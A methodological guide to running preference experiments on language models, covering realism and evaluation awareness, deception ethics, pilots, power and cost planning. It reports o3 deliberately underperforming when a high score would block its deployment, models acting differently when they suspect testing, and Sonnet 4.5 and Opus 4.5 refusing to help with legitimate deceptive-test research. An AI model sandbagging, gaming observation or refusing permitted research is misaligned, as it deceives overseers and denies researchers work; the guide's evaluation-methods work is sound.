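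None of these studies compares how a model ranks options when it does and doesn't think it is being tested. The two-task researcher could make a similar comparison by running every scenario twice, once unchanged and once with the true statement "This is part of a research experiment" at the top of both versions, and computing D for each set. If the two values are close, announcing the experiment makes little difference to her endpoint. With 200 scenarios and the spread assumed earlier, the interval for the difference would extend about 0.05 on either side, if the two sets of changes were independent. She could rule out a large effect but not one somewhat smaller than her threshold for success.

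### Realism costs control

Suppose she rewrites the leaflet scenario as a message from a volunteer at a clinic. The printer closes at five, there is time for only one leaflet, and the flu one goes to three thousand households while the other goes to forty. This sounds like a real request, but it also adds a deadline, a sympathetic person and a strong hint about what that person wants. If the model now picks B more often, she can't tell which detail caused the change. The bare version looks like a questionnaire, but it differs from its partner by only one sentence, so she can attribute a change in the model's choices to that sentence.

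Ahlqvist and colleagues found that as their method made conversations more natural, the conversations followed the instructions for what to test less closely. More rounds of criticism produced the largest gains in realism but steadily weakened adherence to the instructions. The decline was steepest with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the test's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved among the tests that followed the instructions, so the trade-off isn't absolute. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's automatic generation can't guarantee that two cases differ by exactly one word, though Bloom can use fixed prompts instead for single-message tests.

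Fixed prompts offer the researcher a reasonable compromise. She can write the volunteer's message once, give both leaflets the same deadline and similar audiences, and have a program insert the sentence about helping more people into only one version. The extra detail is then the same in both versions, but it could still affect how strongly the model responds to the sentence, so she should vary the setting across scenarios and keep some without the detail for comparison. This works only for a single message, because in a longer conversation the model's replies can differ, and the two versions then differ by more than the inserted sentence.

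She should also compare how realistic the two versions are. If judges recognize the version with the added sentence as a test more often than the plain one, the sentence may be making the test easier to detect as well as changing the stakes, and D would combine both effects.

### Asking openly

Much of this effort is unnecessary if the researcher only wants to know the model's stated preference between tasks. She can ask an openly hypothetical question, which doesn't have to pass as real, and word the options exactly as she likes.

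Such answers can also carry over to other situations. In Slama and colleagues' work, models' choices in a plain quiz predicted which charities they later recommended. Betley and colleagues asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick one of two at random for an undecided user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher, although nobody had asked for their opinion in those conversations.

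So an open question is a valid measure of stated preference, and sometimes a useful predictor. Since the pattern held for only some of the Claude models, the researcher has to test the prediction on her own model before claiming that its answers show what it would do at work. Asking openly doesn't guarantee an honest answer either. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model knew that it was being evaluated and learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version of o3 took misaligned actions, here meaning that it underperformed on purpose, in 10.8% of runs.

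Asking a model directly is better than disguising the question in an elaborate scenario when the claim is only that the model "says it would rather do B". A researcher needs a test close to the real situation to claim that the model will put more effort into B when a user assigns both A and B.

### Is it wrong to deceive the model?

A convincing scenario usually involves deception. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, lying to one to learn what it wants may wrong it. Human participants would normally get an explanation afterwards, but that does little for a model that keeps no memory of the conversation.

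Models sometimes object to helping with deceptive tests. When a researcher on Souly and colleagues' team asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format descriptions of the test scenarios, it refused to assist with research involving deception. Another researcher asked for help editing transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after reading a written justification, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. These two anecdotes don't settle whether deception harms anyone, because training in honesty would explain the objections without any harm to the model.

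Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could worsen if generated tests end up in later models' training data. A model trained on many accounts of researchers posing as users may be more likely to treat a conversation with a user as a test.

The argument for deceiving the model is that a company about to deploy it needs to know how it acts unobserved, and nobody can find that out by announcing the observation. This argument is strong in tests for sabotage but much weaker for leaflets, where the researcher can avoid most of the deception. She can take two real leaflets from a charity that wants them shortened, pass on whatever the model produces, and include the sentence about helping more people only where it is true. She doesn't mention that the model's choice is also being recorded, but she tells it nothing false.

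### What to fix before the run

The realism review gives the researcher new choices, and each could serve a specification search. She could rewrite scenarios until the judge approves, change the judge, or explain away a disappointing result by saying the model recognized the scenario as a test. Her registration therefore needs entries covering these choices.

| Entry | What she writes |
| --- | --- |
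| Realism rating | Blind pairs, each shown in both orders, plus a separate 0–10 rating for each scenario |
| Comparison set | 30 real messages that give a model two jobs, similar to her scenarios in length and subject |
| Raters | Two named models from different companies, with their prompts, and two people who edit leaflets; none of them knows the prediction or sees the target's answers |
| Threshold | A scenario needs a win rate of at least 30% from each model, and both people must call it plausible; otherwise she rewrites it once, has its facts checked again, and drops it if it still fails |
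| Awareness scale | 0 for no mention of testing, 1 for a possible or ambiguous mention, 2 for an explicit statement, 3 for changing the answer because of it |
| Runs that mention testing | They stay in the main analysis; a second analysis leaves out those scoring 2 or 3 |
| Limit on awareness | If more than 10% of runs in either version score 2 or 3, she limits her conclusion to choices the model makes when it often suspects a test |

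The awareness scale follows the one Heidari and colleagues gave their judge, but the 30% and 10% figures are her own judgements. She applies the threshold to the prompts before the target model answers, so she can't select scenarios for their results. She can test the judge that searches for remarks by planting some, as she planted errors to test her validators. There is a precedent for limiting awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model too often talked about being tested.

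Leaving the suspicious runs out of the main analysis can create a difference that isn't in the full data. Suppose she has switched reasoning on, and in every scenario the model picks B in 50 of 100 runs with the added sentence and 50 of 100 without it, so D is zero. In 20 of the runs with the sentence, the model explicitly remarks that this looks like a test of altruism, and in 16 of those it picks A. None of the runs without the sentence include such a remark. If she drops the 20 runs, B wins 46 of the remaining 80, or 57.5%, and D becomes 0.075, which could pass her decision rule.

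That figure might mean that the sentence moves the model towards B when it doesn't treat the scenario as a test. It might equally mean that the model was more likely to comment on the test in runs where it would have picked A anyway. Her data can't distinguish these explanations, because the comments came after the sentence and may depend on it. If she hadn't preregistered her main analysis, she could have reported either zero or 0.075.

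## What may a pilot run decide?

Many entries in the researcher's registration are guesses about answers she hasn't seen. She has assumed that the model will reply with a bare "A" or "B", that it will seldom refuse, and that the changes will vary by a certain amount across scenarios. A pilot run is a small early run that tests the instrument or helps to plan the main run. It lets her check these guesses, but it also gives her a first estimate of D, and she may then be tempted to adjust the experiment until D looks right.

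### Faults a pilot can expose

Suppose she pilots 20 scenarios. The table lists some problems she might find, with a repair for each and a change that would turn the pilot into a specification search.

| Pilot finding | Repair | Change that favours her prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her program can't read 12% of the answers, mostly because the model writes "B." with a full stop | Accept the full stop in both versions | Count "either, though B sounds useful" as B |
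| The model refuses to choose in 30% of runs | Find the phrase that triggers the refusals and reword it in both versions | Leave refusals out of the total because D is larger without them |
| In some plain versions the model always picks B | Replace those scenarios from a reserve list | Replace the scenarios in which the added sentence made no difference |
| The changes vary more than she assumed | Plan a larger main run | Drop the scenarios with the largest falls |
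| In the extra runs with reasoning on, answers average 900 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), and some hit the length limit before the choice | Raise the limit in both versions and revise the budget | Raise the limit only in the version with the sentence |

She would have the same reason to make each repair in the middle column if D had come out negative. As a further safeguard, she can have her program hide D until she has finished the repairs.

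In medicine too, *Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US government's centre for research on complementary medicine (NCCIH), lists a preliminary test of the hypothesis among the common misuses of pilots. But *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* examined 26 pilots for randomised trials, published in 2007 and 2008, and found hypothesis tests in 21 of them.

Choosing the endpoint is a harder case. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* lists selecting the main outcome measure among seven accepted purposes of a pilot. The two-task researcher could reasonably drop an endpoint based on free-text explanations because two readers kept scoring them differently, but not because the explanations showed no effect while the choices did.

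A small pilot can easily miss a fault. If none of 20 pilot scenarios draws a refusal, up to about 14% of all such scenarios could still do so, at 95% confidence. But 20 scenarios are plenty to discover that the program misreads half the answers. In *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues (2026) argue that a pilot needs to be large enough for the decision based on it, and that sometimes researchers should not base any decision on a pilot.

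### Picking the wording that worked

Suppose the researcher tries five wordings of the sentence about helping more people, and none has any average effect in scenarios of this kind. She uses more repeats than before, so the changes have a standard deviation of 0.20 across scenarios instead of the 0.27 assumed earlier. If the five pilot results are independent, the largest of the five D values will be about 0.05 on average, which is her threshold for success.

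Some of that apparent effect would persist if she reran the same 20 scenarios. If half the variance in the changes comes from lasting quirks of the scenarios and half from randomness in the answers, the winning wording will show an average D of about 0.026 in the rerun. On fresh scenarios, its average D will be zero. She therefore needs scenarios for the confirmatory run that she didn't use to choose the wording.

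This kind of tuning also makes her more likely to end up with a wording that hints at what the user wants, and she can't detect the hint by testing the wording on fresh scenarios. Seetahul and colleagues similarly warn that human participants may guess a study's purpose once researchers have adjusted a manipulation until it gives a clean effect.

### The inflated pilot estimate

Using the pilot's D to plan the size of the main run changes nothing in the prompts, but it can make the main run too small if D overstates the true effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.20. With 20 scenarios, the standard error of D is 0.20 / √20, or about 0.045. D must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.088, to count as a significant rise in a two-sided test at the 5% level. In every pilot that shows a significant rise, D is at least 1.75 times the true effect.

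To plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect has size d, she would calculate

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.20 / d)²

where n is the number of scenarios. If she enters the pilot's 0.088, she gets 41. With 41 scenarios her chance of detecting the true effect of 0.05 is only about 36%. For 80% she needs 126. These figures use the normal approximation. A t-test would raise the pilot's threshold to about 0.094 and the final number to 128.

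The example is a favorable case, because 0.088 is the smallest D that could have been significant. Only about one pilot in five would reach significance, and the average D among those would be 0.113. If she planned from that average, she would choose 25 scenarios and have about 24% power.

Ignoring significance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the researcher enters the pilot's D into the sample-size formula and abandons the project if the result is more than the 200 scenarios she can run. She would abandon it after about 41% of pilots, even though 200 scenarios would have given her 94% power. After the other pilots, her main run would have about 50% power on average, while she believed it had 80%.

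Kraemer and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, call these the two most likely outcomes in clinical research. Researchers abort studies worth doing, and the studies they go ahead with are too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call the second outcome follow-up bias. A researcher follows up only when the planned study looks feasible, which happens mostly when the pilot has overestimated the effect. In their simulations, which compared separate groups of participants, main studies planned from small pilots fell short of the intended power even without publication bias. The two-task researcher compares two versions of the same scenario instead, but the selection works the same way.

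### Planning from the smallest effect that matters

A better calculation starts from the smallest effect the researchers would care about. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of the psychologist Daniël Lakens's online textbook, explains that researchers don't know the true effect before a study, so they can't choose a sample size that guarantees a given power to detect it. They can guarantee power only for an effect they specify, and they have to justify that choice.

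The two-task researcher has already argued that a rise below 0.05 would be too small to matter. If she enters 0.05 in the formula, she gets 126 scenarios, whatever the pilot showed. With that number, a true effect of 0.05 has an 80% chance of producing a confidence interval above zero. The chapter also advises researchers to plan for the possibility of no effect. The same 126 scenarios are enough for this case, because if the true effect is zero, the whole interval has an 80% chance of lying below 0.05, which counts against the prediction under her rule.

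Her rule also requires the measured D to be at least 0.05 for the result to support the prediction. If the true effect is exactly 0.05, the measured value will fall short half the time, however many scenarios she runs. With her registered 200 scenarios, she has an 80% chance of supporting the prediction only if the true effect is about 0.062 or more. She should either state the 0.062 figure in the registration or lower the minimum for the measured value.

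She can still estimate the standard deviation from the pilot, although not very precisely. An estimate of 0.20 from 20 scenarios is compatible with a true value from 0.15 to 0.29, which corresponds to sample sizes from 73 to 268. She would be wise to plan for a standard deviation in the upper half of that range, as far as her budget for scenarios and repeats allows.

### Tuning on the plain version

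She can avoid much of the temptation by not running the version with the added sentence during the pilot. Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) reports similar advice from Kraemer to take planning estimates only from the control group, which doesn't get the treatment. Researchers then add to that baseline the smallest improvement that would matter to patients.

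In the two-task experiment, the plain version is the control condition. The researcher can use it to find unreadable answers, refusals, and scenarios in which the model always or never picks B. She needs both versions to estimate the standard deviation of the changes, but a program can run them and print only that number. When the changes are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation carries no information about D, and therefore none about whether her prediction is succeeding.

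She still has to decide what to do about the faults. Vaccaro allows researchers to register in stages, with the rules for moving from one stage to the next fixed at the start. In her example, a researcher registers that if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the prompts will get 500 more tokens of context, and that if it is above 90%, harder items from a backup set will replace the originals. The rules have to exist before the pilot data do. For the two-task experiment, they might read:

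> In stage 1, we run the plain version of 20 development scenarios ten times each. If more than 5% of the answers are unreadable to the program, we revise the answer format in both versions and try again, at most twice. In stage 2, we run the plain version of 260 new scenarios ten times each and drop any in which the model picks B fewer than two times or more than eight times. A program draws 200 of the rest at random. If fewer than 200 remain, we use them all. In stage 3, we set aside all earlier answers and run both versions of the selected scenarios.

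A researcher can also register targets for a whole set of scenarios, such as the model choosing B 40% to 60% of the time on average, and then adjust the plain versions until they meet those targets.

In the third stage, she collects new answers to both versions, because reusing the ten screening answers to each plain version could show an effect even if the sentence had none. Suppose the model's true rate of choosing B is 70% in some scenarios. By chance, about 15% of these will give nine or ten Bs in the screening, and she will drop them. In the scenarios she keeps, the screening answers will average about 66% B. If the version with the sentence then gives the true 70%, D will rise by nearly 0.04 in these scenarios although the sentence did nothing.

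Screening also narrows her conclusion. She has left out choices where the model strongly prefers one option, so a positive result would show that the sentence can change the model's choice when its preference is weak. It would not show whether the sentence matters when the model strongly prefers A.

### Predictions frozen before and after the pilot

If the researcher freezes her prediction before the pilot, she can claim that she expected a rise, and set her 70% probability and her estimate of 0.08, before seeing this model respond to the added sentence. If the pilot includes both versions, it also tests the prediction, but only weakly, because the interval extends about 0.09 on either side of D. She should report that result whether or not it supports her prediction.

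Suppose instead that she runs the pilot first, sees a D of 0.10, and only then predicts a rise. The confirmatory run is still a proper test, because if no effect exists, fresh scenarios will give a false positive only 5% of the time, with or without the pilot. A success would support the claim that an effect she had noticed in 20 scenarios holds more widely. But she couldn't present it as a successful forecast from theory, and her 70% would partly reflect the pilot result. Xu and Chen were in this position for part of their first study because of their pilot.

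She can keep both kinds of evidence by freezing one file before the pilot and another after it. The first holds the prediction and the rules for each stage. The second holds the final prompts and settings, with an amendment explaining every difference from the first. If the pilot lowers her estimate of D from 0.08 to 0.04, readers can see and score both forecasts.

The second file should also state where the pilot ends and the confirmatory run begins, which Vaccaro asks every registration to make explicit. Seetahul and colleagues define a pilot by its purpose, which is to inform later decisions, so a large run can still be a pilot. A researcher who runs 200 scenarios as a pilot can't later count them as the main experiment just because they came out well.

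### Disclosing the pilot history

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. She gives the example of someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. That person may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know, because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected pattern. Handley-Miner and colleagues (2025), in *A call for greater transparency in piloting*, want psychologists to include a short statement on pilots in their articles. The two-task researcher's statement might read:

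> Before registration, we tried six wordings of the added sentence on 20 development scenarios. D ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, and we chose the wording that gave 0.09. We also tried a second model and dropped it because it refused 40% of the choices. None of these scenarios or answers is part of the main run.

If the main run succeeds, it is sound evidence that the chosen wording shifts the model's preferences in new scenarios. But five other wordings with much the same meaning gave smaller shifts, so the reader has reason to doubt that the model is responding to the number of people helped. Without the statement disclosing those smaller shifts, the same main result would seem to support a broader conclusion.

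Readers have to take this statement on trust, as they do the attestation, but Vaccaro argues that a false statement in a dated record is riskier than silence, especially if the researcher also has to share her raw outputs. Researchers should also write down each pilot's purpose before running it. Thabane and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial on pilot studies*, report that most of the pilot projects they saw while reviewing applications for an ethics board had neither clear aims nor criteria for success.

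### When pilot data can join the main data

The researcher may want to add the pilot's 20 scenarios to the main run. Suppose the sentence has no effect, but the pilot shows a significant rise by chance. If she then runs 106 more scenarios and analyses all 126 together, she has about a 13% chance of finding a significant rise, compared with 2.5% if she leaves the pilot out. The chance is higher because she included the pilot only after seeing a favourable result, which pulls the average up.

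A dishonest researcher may gain little by abandoning studies after unpromising pilots. In *Pilot-Dropping Backfires*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2018) simulated a researcher who wants a false positive from a study with 100 people in each of two groups. Running complete studies until one succeeds takes 4,000 people on average. If she instead starts each study with 25 people per group and abandons it when the p-value is above 0.05, she needs about 50% more people, because she also abandons studies that would have succeeded. The best cut-off, a p-value near 0.30, only reduces the average from 4,000 to about 3,400.

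They conclude that dropping pilots is not particularly worrying. This is less reassuring for experiments on language models, where a few thousand extra answers cost very little. They also describe a more effective method, pilot-hacking, in which the researcher analyses one pilot in many ways until a result looks significant, then collects more data and applies the same analysis to the pilot and new data together. She may feel that she has been honest.

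She can include pilot data in the main data if she registers them as part of it beforehand. In an internal pilot, she uses the first scenarios of the main run to estimate the standard deviation, and a registered formula then sets the final number of scenarios. If the first 40 scenarios give a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.20, the formula above, with d still at 0.05, gives 181 scenarios, so she runs 141 more and analyses them all. She may not change anything else in between. If she rewords a prompt after the first 40, she has to leave those answers out because they belong to a different experiment. The false-positive rate can rise slightly when the internal pilot is small, because a sample that happens to show too little variation also leads her to stop too soon.

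### Looking at the results twice

An internal pilot uses only the standard deviation. A researcher who also checks D along the way gets an extra chance of a false positive. Suppose again that the sentence has no effect. She tests 100 scenarios at the 5% level and, if she finds nothing, adds another 100 and tests all 200 at the same level. Her overall chance of a false positive is about 8.3%. The first test contributes 5 percentage points, and the second adds only about 3.3 because half its data were already in the first.

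She runs the same risk if she stops after the first test succeeds but would have continued had it failed. A reader would see a single test of 100 scenarios and assume a 5% error rate. The rate rises with more looks, reaching 14.2% with five equally spaced looks and 37.4% with a hundred, according to *Sequential Analysis*, another chapter of Lakens's textbook.

A sequential test solves this by dividing the 5% between the looks in advance. The Pocock correction applies the same stricter level at every look. With two looks the level is 2.94%, so D must exceed 2.178 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the researcher should widen her confidence intervals to match. The O'Brien–Fleming correction leaves most of the 5% for the last look. With three looks, it requires 3.471 standard errors at the first, 2.454 at the second and 2.004 at the last. It suits a researcher who mainly wants to catch problems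 early and doesn't expect to stop.

Looking early usually reduces the number of scenarios needed if the effect is real. The two-task researcher needs 169 scenarios to detect an effect of 0.05 with 90% power in a single test. With the Pocock correction, she would look after 93 scenarios and, if necessary, again after 186. If the true effect is 0.05, she has about a 59% chance of stopping at the first look and would use about 130 scenarios on average. If there is no effect, she would use about 182, slightly more than the single test requires. A run that stops early also tends to overstate D, for the same reason as a significant pilot, so she should report the early stop.

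Her pilot could count as the first look if she registered it as one and changed nothing afterwards. She can also vary the timing of looks by using alpha spending, a method in which she registers a function that sets how much of the 5% she may have used by any point in the run. She then recalculates the threshold when a look comes earlier or later than planned. She may look after 110 scenarios because the provider's service failed at 93, but not because she checked the first 93 and found a D just short of significance, since the decision to look would then depend on the result.

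## How many scenarios and repeats does the budget allow?

The sample sizes above are based on a fixed standard deviation of the changes, but the researcher partly controls it. More repeats make the measured change in each scenario less noisy, but they leave less money for additional scenarios.

### Why 100 repeats are not 100 scenarios

The measured changes differ from one scenario to the next for two reasons. The sentence about helping more people may have a larger true effect in some scenarios than in others. Call the variance of these true changes B, for "between scenarios". The model also answers partly at random, so a single pair of runs, one on each version, gives only a noisy reading of the true change. Call the variance of that reading W, for "within a scenario". With n scenarios and k repeats of each version, the variance of D is

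Var(D) = B/n + W/(nk)

and its square root is the standard error. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more scenarios shrink both.

Suppose B is 0.024 and W is 0.32. If she runs one scenario 100 times, the standard error is √(0.024 + 0.0032), or about 0.165. A million repeats would only reduce it to 0.155, because she would know that scenario's true change almost exactly but nothing about the others. Running a hundred scenarios once each takes the same number of runs as the first design and gives a standard error of 0.059. With a single scenario she also couldn't estimate B, so she couldn't tell from her data how imprecise the result was.

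She can estimate both variances from a pilot that repeats each scenario several times. The average variance among pairs of runs on the same scenario gives W. The variance of the measured changes across scenarios is B + W/k, so she subtracts W/k to get B. With 20 repeats, the values assumed here give a standard deviation of 0.20, consistent with the earlier calculations.

### The best split

Let c be the cost of a checked scenario and r the cost of one repeat, meaning a pair of runs. The experiment costs n(c + kr). With a budget M she can afford M / (c + kr) scenarios, and putting that in place of n gives

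Var(D) = (B + W/k)(c + kr) / M = (Bc + Wr + Bkr + Wc/k) / M

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on k. One rises with k, the other falls, and their product is always BWcr. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal, so she sets Bkr equal to Wc/k and gets

k = √((W/B) × (c/r))

The researcher needs more repeats per scenario when answers vary a lot from run to run, or when a scenario costs much more than a run. The formula for the number of repeats doesn't include the budget, so she should spend any extra money on more scenarios and keep the number of repeats per scenario the same.

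Suppose a checked scenario costs $4, a pair of runs costs $0.04 and she has $600. The best k is √(13.3 × 100), or about 37 pairs per scenario. Each scenario then costs $5.48 in total, so she can afford 109.

| Repeats per version | Scenarios for $600 | Standard error of D | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 148 | 0.048 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 136 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 125 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
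| 37 | 109 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| 60 | 93 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.023 | 0.063 |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design has 80% power to detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the best design it is about 0.05, the smallest rise she cares about. The true effect has to be about 0.065 for an 80% chance of meeting her full decision rule.

Anything from 20 to 60 repeats works almost as well as 37, so she can choose k with rough estimates of B and W, but she needs precise ones to know what size of effect the design can detect. If B were really 0.048, 37 repeats would still be close to the best choice, but the minimum detectable effect would rise to 0.064.

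Her draft registration specified 200 scenarios with ten repeats. At these prices, that design would cost $880 and give a standard error of 0.0167, only slightly better than the 0.0173 she could get for $597. She should change the plan before she freezes it.

### Getting more from the same runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard statistical methods from other sciences to language-model tests, and much current practice follows that paper. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down. His sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions has the same form as the one she used after her pilot, with the variance split into its two parts:

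n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (B + W/k) / d²

where d is the effect to detect. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

The formula assumes a paired comparison, in which both conditions use the same scenarios. In the two-task experiment, the model may pick B in 10% of runs on one scenario and 90% on another, regardless of the added sentence. Comparing the two versions of each scenario cancels most of that variation. If the rate of choosing B has a standard deviation of 0.3 across scenarios in both versions, analysing the same 109 scenarios as two unrelated sets of answers would give a standard error of 0.042 instead of 0.017. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing and reports that it can reveal differences several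 times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove W, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. A rise from 30% to 45% would disappear, because the model would pick A in both versions, and a rise from 48% to 52% would become a jump from 0% to 100%. In Miller's true-or-false example, zero temperature removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them.

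A better way to remove W, if the provider reveals them, is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to its next word. If the model answers with only "A" or "B" and doesn't reason first, one call per version is enough to get the rate at which it chooses B. For $600 she could then afford 149 scenarios, with a standard error of about 0.013.

She could also give more repeats to the scenarios that need them. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes asking every question a few times, then dividing the remaining calls in proportion to each question's standard deviation. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested their own allocation method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration. The method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with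 a median reduction of 30.6%. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes software that stops sampling where the estimate is precise. In a 200-item test with ten planned repeats, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions.

The two-task researcher would gain less from an adaptive scheme. With 37 repeats, randomness within scenarios accounts for only about a quarter of the variance of D, so eliminating it would lower the standard error from 0.0173 to 0.0148. The scheme would also add rules to her registration, which she could change after seeing some answers.

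### Related scenarios

All these figures assume that the scenarios are independent. Suppose she writes 22 basic situations and makes five variants of each, so that one situation gives her five pairs of health leaflets. If the sentence has an unusually large effect on one pair, it will probably have one on the other four. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. As with validators who share errors, she finds the equivalent number of independent scenarios by dividing by a correction, here called the design effect,

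1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of scenarios per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two scenarios in the same cluster. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 3, so her 110 scenarios carry as much information as about 37 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.017 to 0.030, and the minimum detectable effect to 0.084.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when school mathematics problems are generated from shared templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval, which ignores templates, contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template samples. Clustering mattered less for programming tasks. Qiu estimates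 that 40 tasks drawn from two software projects were worth about 26 drawn at random from a set covering 12 projects.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlations within each cluster. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. But the method needs a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu resampled whole templates, which serves the same purpose, and with ten templates the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Coverage was about 93% when Qiu instead took the ordinary interval and multiplied its width by the square root of a design effect estimated from separate pilot data.

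Qiu estimates that such a pilot needs several problems from each of at least 15 sources. In the mathematics test, the pilot used more model calls than the evaluation it was meant to plan. For a single experiment, the two-task researcher would do better to base each scenario on a different situation. Her correlation might also be lower than Qiu's, because she would be correlating changes, and pairing removes some of what related scenarios have in common.

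### One wording and a few models

Some errors don't shrink with more scenarios or more repeats. If the two-task researcher uses one wording of the added sentence throughout, any quirk of that wording affects all 109 scenarios. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes an experiment with a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The questions were already written, so the best plan was to use calls on new questions first. Once a plan had used all 200 available questions, moving on to new prompt wordings gave roughly half the error of keeping a single wording. If the researcher wants a conclusion about the idea of helping more people rather than about one sentence, she could spread several registered wordings across her scenarios with almost no extra work.

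The same applies to models. Her 109 scenarios support a conclusion only about how one model responds to such choices, however many answers she collects from it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different people. The model's answers all come from the same network with the same training history, so treating them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size.

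Suppose she runs three models and gets D values of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.13. The average is 0.07, but a 95% interval calculated as if the three models were a random sample runs from about −0.07 to 0.21. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because she picked the models and they may share training data and methods. Lin advises researchers with very few models to describe those models and not to generalise beyond them. A second model is still worth running, because she might find that her result is specific to the first. It needs no new scenarios, so it would cost her about $161 instead of $597.

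### Intervals for small samples

A 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of independent values comes closer to following a normal distribution as the number of values grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy, and counted how often such intervals contained it. With 100 right-or-wrong questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer questions they contained it much less often.

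The method fails completely when every answer is the same. If none of the 20 pilot scenarios draws a refusal, the normal interval for the refusal rate runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, runs from 0% to about 16%. So does a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all refusal rates as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for simple proportions. For paired or clustered questions, they found that Bayesian models designed for that structure worked best in small samples. Their main simulations favored the Bayesian method by drawing the true accuracies from the distribution it assumed, but it still generally did at least as well as the normal method in further tests with other distributions.

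The two-task researcher faces less risk, because each of her 109 values is an average over 37 pairs of runs rather than a single right or wrong answer. Her registered t-based interval is also slightly wider than one based on the normal distribution. She could still have a problem if the model gave the same answer in nearly every run. If she had 20 scenarios and none showed any change, her interval would have zero width, and under her rule she would declare the prediction refuted with complete certainty. She should therefore register what she will do if, for example, more than half the changes are exactly zero.

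### Official guidance in 2026

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicitly stating the statistical model behind a result. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises their work, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Researchers often report one figure without saying which accuracy it measures.

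The standard error of D is 0.009 if she wants a conclusion about these 109 scenarios only, because B then no longer counts as error, and 0.017 if she wants one about similar choices in general. An effect of 0.025 could therefore be clear in her set but too small to generalise. Her hunch is about such choices in general, so she needs the wider interval, based on 0.017.

The summary also describes mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions and within them together. These models can give narrower intervals, but they rest on more assumptions about the data. When each scenario gives one difference, her simpler test is easier to preregister and check.

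The second document, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January as a draft open for comment until 31 March, gives practical advice on running automated tests. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States and the United Kingdom, published guidance that builds on the draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using power analysis to choose the number of questions, running each question several times, and doing small trial runs before the full one. It does not say which of its practices matter most to evaluators with little money. It also excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and therefore preference experiments, but its advice on sample size applies equally well to them.

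### A cost plan

Providers charge separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for GPT-5.5, $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $0.30 and $1.20 for MiniMax M2.7. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) lists $3 and $15 for Kimi K3 at the end of August. *Learn2Play Bench* counts reasoning tokens as written tokens, and reasoning usually makes up most of what a reasoning model writes.

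The leaflet scenario is about 450 tokens long. With reasoning off, a pair of runs on Kimi K3 would cost about $0.003. If the model writes 900 tokens per run, as in the pilot with reasoning on, a pair costs about $0.030. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro read each transcript, record the choice and look for remarks about being tested would add $0.008 per pair, at 1,500 tokens read and 100 written per transcript. Allowing 5% for technical failures brings the total to the assumed $0.04.

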